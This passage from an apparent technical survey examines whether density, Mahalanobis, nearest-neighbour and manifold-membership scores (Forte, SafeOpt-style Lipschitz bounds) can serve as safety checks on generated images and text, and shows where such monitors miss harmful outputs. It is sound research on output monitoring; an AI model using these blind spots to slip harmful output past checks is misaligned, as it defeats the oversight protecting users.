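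The formula is an identity, so it holds whenever the distributions overlap. It is harder to say whether entropy causes most of the gap for real pictures. The paper does not measure this, and it notes that entropy is difficult to estimate in many dimensions.

Kamkari and colleagues describe simplicity geometrically. Real pictures occupy only a thin part of the space of all possible pixel values. The *local intrinsic dimension* at a point is the number of independent directions in which one can move without leaving that part. It is 1 on a thread and 2 on a sheet, even though both are in three-dimensional space.

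A region can have high density and still produce very few samples if its volume is small enough. Suppose a model spreads 99.9% of its probability over a sheet and 0.1% along a distant thread. Each has a standard deviation of 1 in its wide directions and 0.0001 in its thin ones. The thread is thin in two directions and the sheet in only one, so the thread has 10,000 times less volume. This makes the thread about ten times as dense as the sheet at their centres, although only one sample in 1,000 comes from it. The gap can be much larger when more directions are thin. If an unfamiliar region were a tenth as wide as the familiar one in 100 directions and equally wide in the rest, it could be 10^10 times as dense and still produce only about one sample in 10^90.

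This also explains the direction of the effect. A model can give simple unfamiliar data a high density while assigning them almost no total probability. For data more complex than its training examples, a high density would require a lot of total probability, and the model would then generate such data.

The geometry shows that such dense, thin regions are possible, but not why images of house numbers fall in one. Kamkari and colleagues cite earlier studies that found normalising flows rely heavily on correlations between neighbouring pixels. Images of house numbers share many of these correlations with other photographs.

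### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that density is a poor guide to whether a sample belongs, partly because describing the same samples in different coordinates changes their density.

If a number x is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, its density is 1 throughout that range. Recording y = x² instead loses no information, because the square root of y is x. But squaring crowds small values together and spreads large ones apart, so the density of y is 1/(2√y). The point x = 0.1 becomes y = 0.01, where the density is 5, and x = 0.9 becomes y = 0.81, where it is about 0.56. A check with a density threshold of 1 would pass the first point and block the second, although both had the same density before squaring. Squaring doesn't change the probabilities of corresponding ranges. The chance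 that x falls between 0.09 and 0.11 is 2%, and so is the chance that y falls between the squares of those numbers.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a reversible change of coordinates can alter densities almost without limit. If a density is positive everywhere on a convex region, then for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, there is a reversible change of coordinates that makes the density at each point equal its score. They also prove that even when a model trains its representations to follow a known distribution, such as a standard Gaussian, a change of coordinates can swap the densities of any two chosen points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged.

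They also give an example with ordinary pixel values, using a generated picture of 15,625 pixels. Nearly all the pixels were near-black shades, a few were white, and even fewer were one particular dark grey. The near-black shades were far more common than white but covered a proportionally larger volume of colour space, so the two had equal density. A density threshold would therefore pass the white pixels, which stand out, and flag the dark grey ones, which a viewer can hardly distinguish from black.

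In a safety check, a sample's density depends on the coordinates the encoder gives it. Two encoders that keep exactly the same information but stretch different regions can rank the same samples differently by density. Multiplying every embedding by one fixed invertible matrix preserves the ranking, because it changes all densities by the same factor, but two neural networks rarely differ so simply. Text models avoid this problem because they assign probabilities to discrete tokens. However, Le Lan and Dinh note that arbitrary choices, such as how to divide text into tokens, can have a similar effect. This matters for monitors based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text's tokens are on average.

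Coordinates may not explain the result with house numbers. The proof assumes that the true density is positive everywhere. If CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no pictures in common, the true CIFAR-10 density of a house number is zero, and no smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can make it positive. Kamkari and colleagues find it very plausible that the two don't overlap. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that a perfect model would then give house numbers an average log density of minus infinity, so the high densities observed suggest that the model fits poorly. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the slightest random noise in the pixels makes the distributions overlap. That is true, but with very slight noise the density far from any real photograph would still be tiny in pixel coordinates. The high densities of house numbers therefore look like a failure of the fitted models, but the argument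 about coordinates shows that even a perfect fit would not make density a reliable score in general.

### What the repairs assume

Typicality tests flag densities that are unusually high as well as those that are unusually low. Nalisnick and colleagues' 2019 test first estimates H, the average of −log p(x) over the training data. It flags a sample if

|−log p(x) − H| > ε,

with ε set on held-out data. In their experiments this detected the unfamiliar pictures in several of the difficult cases, though results for the same pair of collections varied greatly from one generative model to another.

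The test assumes that an unfamiliar sample has an unusual log density. In the 512-dimensional Gaussian, however, a point whose first coordinate is 22.6 and whose other coordinates are all zero passes because it lies at the typical distance from the centre, even though its first coordinate is 22.6 standard deviations from the mean. The test is also designed for batches, where averaging reduces the noise in the log densities, but a safety check usually has to judge a single output.

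A likelihood ratio divides a sample's density under the model by its density under a reference distribution. A change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. The entropy term also cancels from the average of the log ratio. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test catches more unfamiliar samples than the likelihood ratio at the same false positive rate, provided the reference is the distribution that the unfamiliar samples come from.

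Nobody knows in advance how unfamiliar samples will be distributed. Zhang and Wischik show that many proposed fixes to density scores are different guesses at this distribution. One uses a model trained on a large, general collection of pictures. Another randomly alters the training pictures to preserve their backgrounds but destroy their content. A third corrects for the advantage of simple pictures by scoring each picture x as log₂ p(x) + L(x), where p(x) is its density and L(x) is the number of bits in a compressed copy. Using density alone is also a guess, because it assumes that unfamiliar samples are spread evenly over the space.

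Kamkari and colleagues compared two of these repairs with their own, which accepts a picture only if both its density and its estimated intrinsic dimension are high. For a flow, the estimate is the number of directions in which a small change to z changes the picture by more than a cut-off, which they set from the training data. The AUROC figures below come from the same trained flows.

| Score | CIFAR-10 model, SVHN unfamiliar | CIFAR-10 model, faces unfamiliar | SVHN model, CIFAR-10 unfamiliar | SVHN model, faces unfamiliar |
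|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density alone | 0.063 | 0.391 | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Density corrected by compressed size | 0.835 | 0.479 | 0.771 | 0.639 |
| Likelihood ratio with a second model | 0.299 | 0.396 | 0.302 | 0.099 |
| Density and intrinsic dimension | 0.936 | 0.655 | 0.987 | 0.996 |

The two ratio methods did better than density when the unfamiliar pictures were house numbers, but much worse than density when the model was trained on house numbers. Researchers had often left out such easy cases, so the losses had gone unnoticed. Adding intrinsic dimension caused no losses here, although 0.655 for faces is still weak. These figures also somewhat overstate how well a method with two thresholds would work in practice, because the AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds at each false positive rate, while a developer has to choose both before seeing the unfamiliar samples.

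Intrinsic dimension helps only if unfamiliar samples with high density are simpler than the training data. That is true of images of house numbers, but there is no general reason to expect it of harmful output. A recipe that lists a poisonous mushroom as edible is about as complex as any other recipe.

### Density in embedding space

The strongest reply to this is that researchers were measuring density in the wrong space. In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on embeddings from ResNet-18, a small image classifier, instead of on pixels. This removed the best-known failure. Density distinguished CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.933, compared with less than 0.1 for the pixel models. A much simpler score, the distance to nearby training embeddings, reached 0.927.

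*Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* (2025) reports the same contrast. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 pixels still gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images, while a model of encoder embeddings separated the two much better. This may be because a classifier's embedding leaves out much of the smoothness and fine pixel detail that give simple pictures such high density.

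The improvement did not extend to every collection. Järve and colleagues also tested unfamiliar pictures that closely resembled the training classes:

| Training pictures | Diffusion density | Nearest-neighbour distance | Single Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 0.873 | 0.906 | 0.692 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 0.762 | 0.802 | 0.705 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | 0.522 | 0.816 | 0.709 |

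The diffusion density did about as well as guessing on ImageNet-200. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for 200 classes, and the results in the other two columns support this. Nearest-neighbour distance did well on the same embeddings, so they contained enough information. A larger density model might therefore close the gap, but the results so far show no advantage over measuring distance. A variant that conditions on the classifier's five most likely classes was much steadier, scoring 0.809 on ImageNet-200, though it isn't purely a density score.

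They also prove that density is the best possible score if unfamiliar samples are spread uniformly. One of the two densities in the likelihood ratio is then constant, so ranking by density gives the same order as ranking by the ratio. But whether samples are uniform depends on the coordinates, and Järve and colleagues leave open whether a suitable space always exists. For a safety check, the assumption would mean that harmful outputs are no more common near harmless ones than anywhere else. The poisonous recipe is a counterexample, because a recipe with a mistake in it is usually mostly correct and therefore close to harmless recipes.

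Using several encoders may reduce dependence on any one embedding space. *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) finds that the changes a density model detects depend on the geometry of its encoder's space. Its method fits a diffusion model to each encoder's embeddings and judges a sample by the model under which it is most unusual.

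### Scoring a generator's own output

Most of these experiments test whether a picture from elsewhere resembles the training data. A generator's density is a weaker test of its own samples. The generator draws them from its own distribution, so nearly all of them have typical densities, whatever they contain.

Suppose a developer blocks the 1% of outputs with the lowest density. If harm is unrelated to density, this catches 1% of the harmful outputs, which is no better than blocking at random. The filter does better if harmful outputs tend to be garbled or otherwise improbable, and worse if the generator has learned a harmful pattern well and produces it often.

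The problem is worse for language models because the probability of a reply depends on the prompt. If a user asks for instructions for something dangerous and the model tends to comply, those instructions are a likely reply, so a check for improbable replies would not flag them.

A generator can also assign lower densities to its own output than to unrelated samples. Kamkari and colleagues found that a flow trained on pictures of clothing assigned clearly lower densities to the pictures it generated than to handwritten digits. A density threshold low enough to accept the generated pictures would therefore accept the digits as well.

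The test is more informative if the developer measures density with a second model trained on a separate, vetted reference set. Low density under that model means the generator has produced something rare among the vetted examples. Density under the generator itself is also more informative if someone has steered the output towards a target, as Song and Elgammal did with their images, because steered samples are no longer ordinary draws from the generator.

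### Frequency and hazard

Even a perfect density estimate for the vetted examples would measure only how common a sample is among harmless samples. To judge whether a sample is harmful, the developer also needs to know how common it is among harmful ones.

Suppose that 1% of an assistant's replies are harmful. Recipes in verse make up one in a million of the harmless replies and one in a billion of the harmful ones. Advice on doses of medicine makes up one in 10,000 of the harmless replies and one in 1,000 of the harmful ones. By Bayes' rule, about one in 100,000 recipes in verse is harmful, compared with about 9% of the advice on doses. But advice on doses is 100 times as common among the harmless replies, so a check that blocks the rarest kinds of harmless reply first would block the recipes before the advice. A more accurate model of the harmless replies would not change that order, because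 data on harmless replies doesn't include how common each kind is among harmful ones.

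## Measuring distance and manifold membership

A density score requires a model of the reference data, and is unreliable if that model is poor. A distance score only compares a new embedding with the stored reference embeddings, or with their mean and spread. The main studies of these scores tested whether they can identify which dataset a sample came from or measure its quality, but not whether they can detect harm.

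### Mahalanobis distance

A developer computes Mahalanobis distance, which allows for the data's spread in each direction, as follows.

1. Average the reference embeddings to get the mean μ.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each coordinate varies and how pairs of coordinates vary together.
3. For a new embedding x, compute d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)].

Suppose embeddings have two independent coordinates with mean 0 and standard deviations of 2 and 0.2. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both at a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. The first is one standard deviation away and the second is ten, so their Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 10.

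The covariance matrix also reveals unusual combinations of individually ordinary values. If two coordinates each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the distance is about 1.0 for the point (1, 1) and about 4.5 for (1, −1).

For a Gaussian with this mean and covariance, the log density is a constant minus d²/2. A threshold on Mahalanobis distance is therefore also a threshold on density, and the mean gets the best possible score even if no real example lies near it. Suppose half of the reference examples lie around −5 on a line and half around +5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the standard deviation is about 5.1. A sample at 0, which resembles neither group, has a distance of 0, while an ordinary example at 5 has a distance of 0.98.

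*RAINPROOF* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) raises this objection to using a single Gaussian for text generators. Its plots of the embeddings inside translation models show several clusters instead of one. Classifier researchers avoid the problem by fitting a Gaussian to each class. In the example, the sample at 0 would then be five standard deviations from both groups. Free text has no classes, so a developer would first have to choose a number of clusters and divide the reference set into them.

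### Distance to the nearest neighbours

Nearest-neighbour distance requires no assumption about the shape of the data. The developer computes the distance from the new embedding to every reference embedding and takes the k-th smallest as the score. Many implementations first rescale every embedding to length 1. In the example with two groups, the sample at 0 is now correctly measured as far from all the reference embeddings.

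The choice of k matters for safety. If reviewers overlooked one harmful text in the reference set, then with k = 1 every close imitation of it gets an excellent score. With k = 10, an imitation needs ten close neighbours to score that well. But a large k penalises small groups of harmless examples. With k = 50, adding 20 examples of an unfamiliar but harmless kind barely improves the scores of new samples of that kind, because the fiftieth neighbour is still far away.

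A single distance threshold can also be too strict where reference examples are sparse, since a harmless new sample may be far from its neighbours there, and too lenient where they are dense, since the same distance would be unusual.

### Membership of a region made of balls

*Manifold membership* adapts the permitted distance to the local spacing of the data. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (2019) introduced the method to compare a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. The method estimates in two steps the region that the real data occupy.

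1. For each reference point, find the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set.
2. Draw a ball around the point with that radius.

A new sample belongs to the region if it falls inside any ball. Suppose the reference points lie at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20 on a line, and k is 2:

| Reference point | Radius | Ball |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 to 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 to 3 |
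| 3 | 2 | 1 to 5 |
| 20 | 18 | 2 to 38 |

Without the outlier at 20, the region would run from −2 to 5. The outlier's two nearest neighbours are in the cluster, so its ball has a radius of 18 and extends the region to 38. A sample at 35 passes, although it is 15 from the closest reference point, while a sample at −2.5 fails at a distance of 2.5.

Outliers can distort the estimated region more in high dimensions. In 512 dimensions, a ball only 10% wider than another has about 10²¹ times its volume, so the widest balls can make up almost all of the region's volume. *Toward a Generalization Metric for Deep Generative Models* (2020) gives an extreme case using the two training examples farthest apart. Balls around these two, each reaching to the other, contain every other training example. A generator that only copied those two examples would therefore appear to cover the whole training set.

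*Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models* (2020) reduces this problem by counting how many balls contain a sample and dividing by k. It calls the result "density", but *A Unifying Information-theoretic Perspective on Evaluating Generative Models* (2024) points out that this is not probability density. In the example, a sample at 1.5 lies in four balls and scores 2, and the sample at 35 lies in one and scores 0.5. But a sample at −1, just outside the cluster, also scores 0.5, so this method doesn't fully remove the outlier's influence.

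Ball membership is only a yes or no, so it cannot rank samples. *Refining Diffusion Planner for Reliable Behavior Synthesis* (2023) therefore uses two other scores that grade individual samples. The *realism score* divides each ball's radius by the sample's distance from its centre and takes the largest result. The *rarity score*, from *Rarity Score* (2022), is the radius of the smallest ball that contains the sample. It distinguishes the two samples that density could not, because the smallest ball has a radius of 2 for the sample at −1 and 18 for the one at 35. A sample outside every ball has no rarity score, so a check would have to treat it separately.

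### How Forte combines four measures

Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues (2024), in *Forte*, turned these ideas into a detector for individual images. Besides the balls around reference points, Forte draws a ball around each new sample, reaching to its k-th nearest neighbour among the other new samples. It then computes four measures:

| Measure | Value for one new sample |
|---|---|
| Precision | 1 if the sample lies in any reference point's ball, otherwise 0 |
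| Recall | The share of reference points inside the sample's own ball |
| Density | The same share, divided by k |
| Coverage | 1 if the closest reference point is inside the sample's own ball, otherwise 0 |

Precision and recall are used here as they are in evaluating whole sets of images. Precision measures how many generated images look real, and recall measures how much of the real variety the generator reproduces, not the share of harmful samples that a check catches.

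The four measures reduce to one yes-or-no answer and one count, because by these formulas density is always recall divided by k, and coverage is 1 exactly when recall is above zero. Using the 2020 definition of density would add a second count, the number of reference balls that contain the sample. An appendix to *Forte* defines density that way, but it changes recall to use the same count. For coverage, the appendix also sets the radius to the distance between the sample and its k-th nearest neighbour in the reference set. The closest reference point can never be farther away than the k-th closest, so coverage would equal 1 for every sample.

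The detector is built around these measures in five steps.

1. Divide the familiar images into three parts. One supplies the reference points, one stands in for new samples, and one is kept for testing.
2. Embed all the images with CLIP, DINOv2 and ViT-MSN, another encoder trained without labels.
3. Compute the four measures for each stand-in image with each encoder, which gives twelve numbers per image.
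4. Fit a simple model to these numbers, such as a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around ordinary examples.
5. Compute the same twelve numbers for a new image and flag it if they are unusual under the model.

The last step can flag an image for having too many reference points nearby as well as too few. This makes the method a kind of typicality test, but it uses twelve interpretable numbers instead of the log density of thousands of pixels.

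Ganguly and colleagues also argue theoretically that if familiar and unfamiliar embeddings follow Gaussians of the same shape, a familiar sample should have a precision of about 1 − e⁻ᵏ, or 99.3% for k = 5, and an unfamiliar sample should have a precision near zero. Their proof assumes that the two centres are very far apart, in which case almost any distance score would work, so it is little help in judging samples close to the border.

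When a safety check uses the new samples' own neighbours, an image's score can depend on the rest of its batch. If an unusual image arrives with many near copies, its ball is tiny and contains no reference points. In a varied batch, the same image's ball may be large enough to contain several. A single output has no batch to supply neighbours. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that recall and coverage make Forte a test of two sets of samples, but they don't consider this a problem in ordinary use, where new samples come from a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar material.

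### Unfamiliar images and synthetic images

Forte did very well at recognising images from unfamiliar collections. The version that uses a mixture of Gaussians distinguished CIFAR-100 from the familiar CIFAR-10, which contains similar small photographs of other objects, with an AUROC of 0.976. The best earlier method that needed no labels, applied to a normalising flow, reached 0.569. When ImageNet was the familiar collection and the unfamiliar images showed closely related object classes, Forte reached 0.950 and the best competitor 0.773.

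Much of this improvement probably comes from the encoders. The flow was trained only on CIFAR-10, while Forte's encoders were trained on far larger collections. Combining encoders also helped. In a test that separated ordinary road vehicles from similar ones such as tow trucks, CLIP alone had an FPR@95 of 61%, compared with 29% for all three encoders and 27% for just CLIP and DINOv2. Perfect separation may have been impossible, because the paper lists minivans in both groups.

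Forte also responds to changes that don't affect what an image shows. It separated ImageNet photographs from artistic renditions of ImageNet objects with an AUROC of 0.936, and from blurred or otherwise corrupted ImageNet photographs with an AUROC of 0.823. In a safety check, most of these detections would be false alarms. The version with a support vector machine perfectly separated magnetic resonance scans from different research collections. This is useful to a hospital whose diagnostic software may fail on another scanner's images, but the separation doesn't mean anything is wrong with the scans.

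The tests on synthetic images show the same distinction. Ganguly and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 2.0 to make pictures of golden retrievers, either from text alone or by altering real photographs to different degrees. They compared Forte with the same kinds of simple density model fitted directly to CLIP embeddings.

| How the picture was made | AUROC, CLIP embeddings | AUROC, Forte |
|---|---|---|
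| Photograph altered at strength 0.3 | 0.612 | 0.683 |
| Photograph altered at strength 0.7 | 0.612 | 0.942 |
| Photograph altered at strength 1.0 | 0.602 | 0.981 |
| From a caption of a real photograph | 0.807 | 0.968 |
| From the name of the breed | 0.757 | 0.983 |

An ordinary picture of a golden retriever is harmless whether a camera or a computer produced it, so detecting that an image is synthetic doesn't show whether it is harmful. If a developer checked an image generator's output using Forte with real photographs as the reference set, Forte could flag most of the output because it is synthetic. A reference set of generated images that people have already approved would avoid this.

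The lightly altered photographs were the hardest to detect, as a real photograph with one small harmful detail added would probably be.

Synthetic images can also differ from real ones by being too typical. In a plot of CLIP embeddings, photographs of real dogs varied most, while images generated from the breed's name were clustered together. The generated images had a reported Mahalanobis distance of 34.3, compared with 43.8 for lightly altered photographs. A check that blocks only distant samples would tend to pass these generated images.

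### Relative distance and generated text

Ren and colleagues carried out the main early study of position scores on a generator's own text. They embedded each generated summary or translation by averaging the network's last-layer vectors across its tokens. They then measured the embedding's squared Mahalanobis distance from the human-written outputs in the training data.

Their improved score, *relative Mahalanobis distance*, subtracts a second squared distance:

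relative distance = d²(x; training examples) − d²(x; background examples).

For summaries, the background consisted of the model's own summaries of a broad collection of web pages. A negative score suggests that the sample is closer to the training examples than to the background. Apart from a constant, the score is twice the log ratio of two Gaussian densities, so it is a likelihood ratio in which web text stands in for unfamiliar samples.

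Here are the AUROC figures for separating outputs on unfamiliar documents from outputs on BBC articles, the kind in the training data:

| Unfamiliar documents | Perplexity | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.860 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.791 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Stories from Reddit | 0.909 | 0.948 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
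| Casual chat conversations | 0.851 | 0.968 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

Perplexity did worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles because the model was often more confident there than on BBC articles. The model's stock summary about copyrighted images may be part of the reason, since a fixed phrase is easy to predict. Nearest-neighbour distance did worse than Mahalanobis distance on these outputs, but Ren and colleagues took k = 1,000 from earlier work and did not tune it. On the CNN and Daily Mail *input* articles, nearest-neighbour distance did better, scoring 0.887 against 0.651 for Mahalanobis distance.

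In translation, perplexity scored between 0.343 and 0.657 at detecting nine unfamiliar collections. Relative distance computed on the outputs scored above 0.78 for eight of them and 0.355 for the ninth, a collection of legal texts. The legal texts shared many words with the training data, and the system translated them better than any other collection in the test. Although relative distance did not identify them as unfamiliar, a developer who wanted good translations would have had no reason to block them.

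### Predicting the quality of an output

Ren and colleagues also used their scores for *selective generation*, in which a system withholds outputs it predicts will be poor. They had workers rate 400 summaries from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with each score using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated.

| Score | τ, BBC summaries only | τ, all four collections |
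|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Relative distance of the output | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Sum of the two percentile ranks | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among BBC summaries, position had almost no relation to quality. The relation was stronger across the pooled collections because position separated the collections, and the model wrote worse summaries of chats than of news. Combining the scores also helped in translation, where τ with an automatic quality score rose from 0.286 for perplexity alone to 0.361 for the combination. For filtering translations, though, relative distance alone beat perplexity only when the system withheld more than about 65% of its output.

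A method can be better than another at detecting unfamiliar text but worse at predicting quality. Ren and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish outputs like those in the training data from background outputs. On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, its AUROC was 0.989, higher than that of relative distance, but its τ with human ratings across all four collections was only 0.213.

The ratings also do not measure harm. Ren and colleagues asked the workers to consider whether each summary was informative, faithful to the article and fluent, and told them that adult language alone did not make a summary bad, so a fluent, accurate summary of dangerous instructions could have received the highest rating.

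Darrin and colleagues tested how filtering by Mahalanobis distance affects a translation system. They set the threshold to pass about 80% of familiar sentences and measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a human one.

| Unfamiliar material | Share of it removed | BLEU of the unfamiliar part, before and after | BLEU overall, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
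| Another language | 60.1% | 18.3, 20.6 | 50.1, 55.3 |
| Another subject area | 62.7% | 43.3, 43.1 | 46.2, 45.4 |

The filter removed a similar share of sentences in both tests but helped in only one. A system that translates Spanish often leaves Catalan sentences partly untranslated, so removing them raises the average translation quality. The system translates medical or parliamentary text nearly as well as text similar to its training data, so in that test the filter mostly discarded good translations.

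The probability that the system assigned to its own translation was a better filter than Mahalanobis distance. Over both tests combined, filtering by probability raised average BLEU by 7.2 points and removed 25.5% of sentences, while filtering by Mahalanobis distance raised it by 2.2 points and removed 33.5%. Perplexity, which is computed from the same probabilities, can therefore help predict how well the system translated a sentence even when it is a poor guide to where the sentence came from.

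### What later work has changed

The objection to a single Gaussian has mattered more in some settings than in others. Järve and colleagues' tests on image embeddings support it, since nearest-neighbour distance beat a single Gaussian. For text, the evidence is mixed. Darrin and colleagues proposed scores based on the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens, and the better of their two main versions beat Mahalanobis distance in each kind of test. But the margins were small for unfamiliar languages (0.95 against 0.92) and unfamiliar dialogue (0.86 against 0.84), and a different version won in each.

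Vazhentsev, Tsvigun and colleagues (2023) confirmed in *Efficient Out-of-Domain Detection for Sequence to Sequence Models* that low-compute scores of this family are competitive. Their density-based scores often detected unfamiliar text better than deep ensembles, which require several trained models. *Scalable Single-Cell Gene Expression Generation with Latent Diffusion Models* (2025) applies the ball method to generated gene-expression data, and *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage* (2025) still treats the large balls around outliers as a source of bias.

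General-purpose language models have made it harder to define what counts as unfamiliar. Darrin and colleagues treated German as the unfamiliar language for BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that was not specifically trained on it. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.66 and the best-performing score had 0.71, both far below the results for specialised translators. BLOOMZ was trained on so much web text that it may well have seen some German anyway. Trust The Typical does not need to define what is unfamiliar to the model, because it applies Forte's design to a reference set of harmless prompts that its developers chose.

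## When nearness to safe examples implies safety

None of the distance scores takes hazard into account. To conclude that a sample is safe because it lies near safe examples, a developer has to assume that hazard changes slowly with position. If the developer can also say how slowly, they can easily calculate how close to a safe example a new sample must be to count as safe.

### How far a known example reaches

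Let h(x) be the hazard of a sample x on a scale from 0 to 1, and let d(x, x′) be the distance between the embeddings of x and x′. The assumption is that some number L satisfies, for every pair of samples,

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′).

Mathematicians call such a function *Lipschitz continuous*. L is the most that hazard can change per unit of distance. If k is an example whose hazard is known, it follows that

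h(x) ≤ h(k) + L · d(x, k).

A developer who tolerates a hazard of up to H can therefore pass every sample within a distance of (H − h(k))/L from k. If the known hazard h(k) is 0.1, the limit H is 0.5 and L is 2, this safe radius is 0.4/2 = 0.2. If L is 8, the radius is 0.05.

Beyond the radius, a sample's distance from a safe example doesn't establish whether it is safe or harmful. With L = 2, a sample at a distance of 0.3 could have any hazard from 0 to 0.7. Blocking it is a precaution, because the distance is not evidence of harm. To show harm this way, we need a known harmful example nearby. If that example has a hazard of 0.9, every sample closer to it than 0.2 has a hazard above 0.5.

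With several known examples, the developer can use whichever gives the lowest bound. The certified region is then a set of overlapping balls, as in manifold membership. But each ball's radius depends on L and the example's hazard, not on the example's distance to its neighbours, so an isolated example doesn't get a larger ball.

An ordinary distance threshold also implies an upper limit on L. Suppose a check passes everything within 0.3 of examples that have a hazard of 0.1, and the hazard limit is again 0.5. The inequality justifies this only if L is at most about 1.33.

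The encoder largely determines whether L can be that small. Suppose a mushroom stew recipe has a hazard of 0.05, the same recipe with a poisonous species has a hazard of 0.95, and their embeddings are 0.01 apart. L must then be at least 90, so the safe radius around an example with a hazard of 0.1 shrinks to about 0.004. (Chemists call similar jumps in the effects of molecules *activity cliffs*.) If a harmless sample and a harmful one have the same embedding, as mirror-image molecules can, no finite L is large enough.

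Some developers may prefer to label samples simply as harmless (0) or harmful (1). The assumption then requires a gap between the two groups. If every harmful sample is at least a distance g from every harmless one, L is 1/g, and any sample closer than g to a harmless example is harmless.

### Why familiar data cannot establish L

Labelled examples can give a lower bound on L, but not an upper bound. Suppose all the known examples lie between 0 and 1 on a line and have a hazard of 0.1. The steepest slope in these data is zero. Beyond 1, hazard might stay at 0.1, or it might rise by 8 per unit of distance and reach 0.9 at 1.1. Both fit the data, and more examples from between 0 and 1 would not distinguish them.

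Even within the familiar region, hazard can peak between examples. If two examples are 0.1 apart, both have a hazard of 0.1, and L is 8, hazard can reach 0.5 halfway between them.

Measuring hazard outside the region would help but may itself be dangerous. In *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) rule out the usual methods of estimating L because they require trials of the unknown system, and those trials already need to be safe. This is a serious obstacle for a robot or a medical treatment, but less so for text, because a reviewer can usually read an unfamiliar reply without releasing it. Such readings still give only a lower limit on L.

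A trustworthy value of L therefore has to come from other knowledge. An engineer may know from physics how strongly a machine can respond to a change in one of its settings. Nobody has comparable knowledge about the coordinates of a text or image encoder, which are a by-product of its training.

### Extending the safe region by measurement

If L is known, a developer can start from a few safe examples and extend the safe region step by step. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that does this while searching for the best option. One intended use is choosing patterns of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad choice can be painful.

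Sui and colleagues describe a reward that must never fall below a floor. In terms of a hazard that must never exceed H, the algorithm works like this:

1. Start with a "seed" set of options that are known to be safe.
2. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements so far. This is a statistical model that gives every option an estimate and a confidence interval, which is usually narrower near options already tested.
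3. Take the upper end u(x) of the interval for each safe option x. Add a new option x′ to the safe set if u(x) + L · d(x, x′) ≤ H for some safe x.
4. Among the safe options, find those that might be the best and those whose measurement might enlarge the safe set. Test whichever of these has the widest interval.
5. Add the result to the measurements and return to step 2.

Ignoring measurement error, suppose the seed is at position 0 with a hazard of 0.1, L is 2 and H is 0.5. The safe set first reaches 0.2. If a test there finds a hazard of 0.2, the set extends by 0.15 to 0.35. If a test at 0.35 finds 0.3, it extends by another 0.1. The steps shorten as the hazard approaches the limit, so the search stops before crossing it. SafeOpt never reaches options on the far side of a dangerous stretch, even if they are much safer. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm with the same information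 could establish that those options are safe.

SafeOpt is proven, with probability at least 1 − δ, to test only safe options and eventually find one close to the best it can safely reach, where δ is a failure probability the user chooses. The proof assumes that the seeds are safe, L is correct, the measurement noise is bounded and averages zero, and there is a known limit on the function's *RKHS norm*, a measure of how irregular the function is relative to the Gaussian process model.

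In one test, SafeOpt recommended films to people whose ratings were already on record. A suggestion counted as unsafe if the user had rated the film below the average rating. Starting from *Return of the Jedi*, SafeOpt suggested *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars* and *Heavy Metal* to one user, who had rated all four above average. The fourth suggestion from a similar algorithm without the safety rule was *So I Married an Axe Murderer*, which the same user had rated below average. Across users, SafeOpt very rarely made unsafe suggestions.

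In this test, each film was a vector of 20 numbers in an embedding space. Sui and colleagues had computed the vectors from other people's ratings, so films that people tended to rate alike were close together. A film's position therefore helped predict the rating that had to stay above the floor. Positions from a general-purpose encoder have no such connection to hazard.

SafeOpt also measures every option it tries, which a position check does not do. Suppose a developer adds each output that passes the check to the reference set without examining it. With L = 2, an output at a distance of 0.2 from an example with a hazard of 0.1 could have a hazard of 0.5. A second output 0.2 from the first could have a hazard of 0.9, yet the check would treat it as near a safe example.

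### How often the guarantee fails in practice

Fiedler and colleagues found that every SafeOpt implementation they knew of used narrower confidence intervals than the proof requires. The required intervals are often so wide that the algorithm cannot explore. Programmers therefore set the width by multiplying the Gaussian process's standard deviation by a fixed number, such as 2.

To test the consequences, they ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on an artificial function, using a slightly cautious value of L computed from the function itself. They also tested a newer formula for valid intervals, with δ set to 1%.

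| Confidence intervals | Runs with at least one unsafe test |
|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier of 2 | 2,862 |
| Valid formula, correct RKHS norm | 0 |
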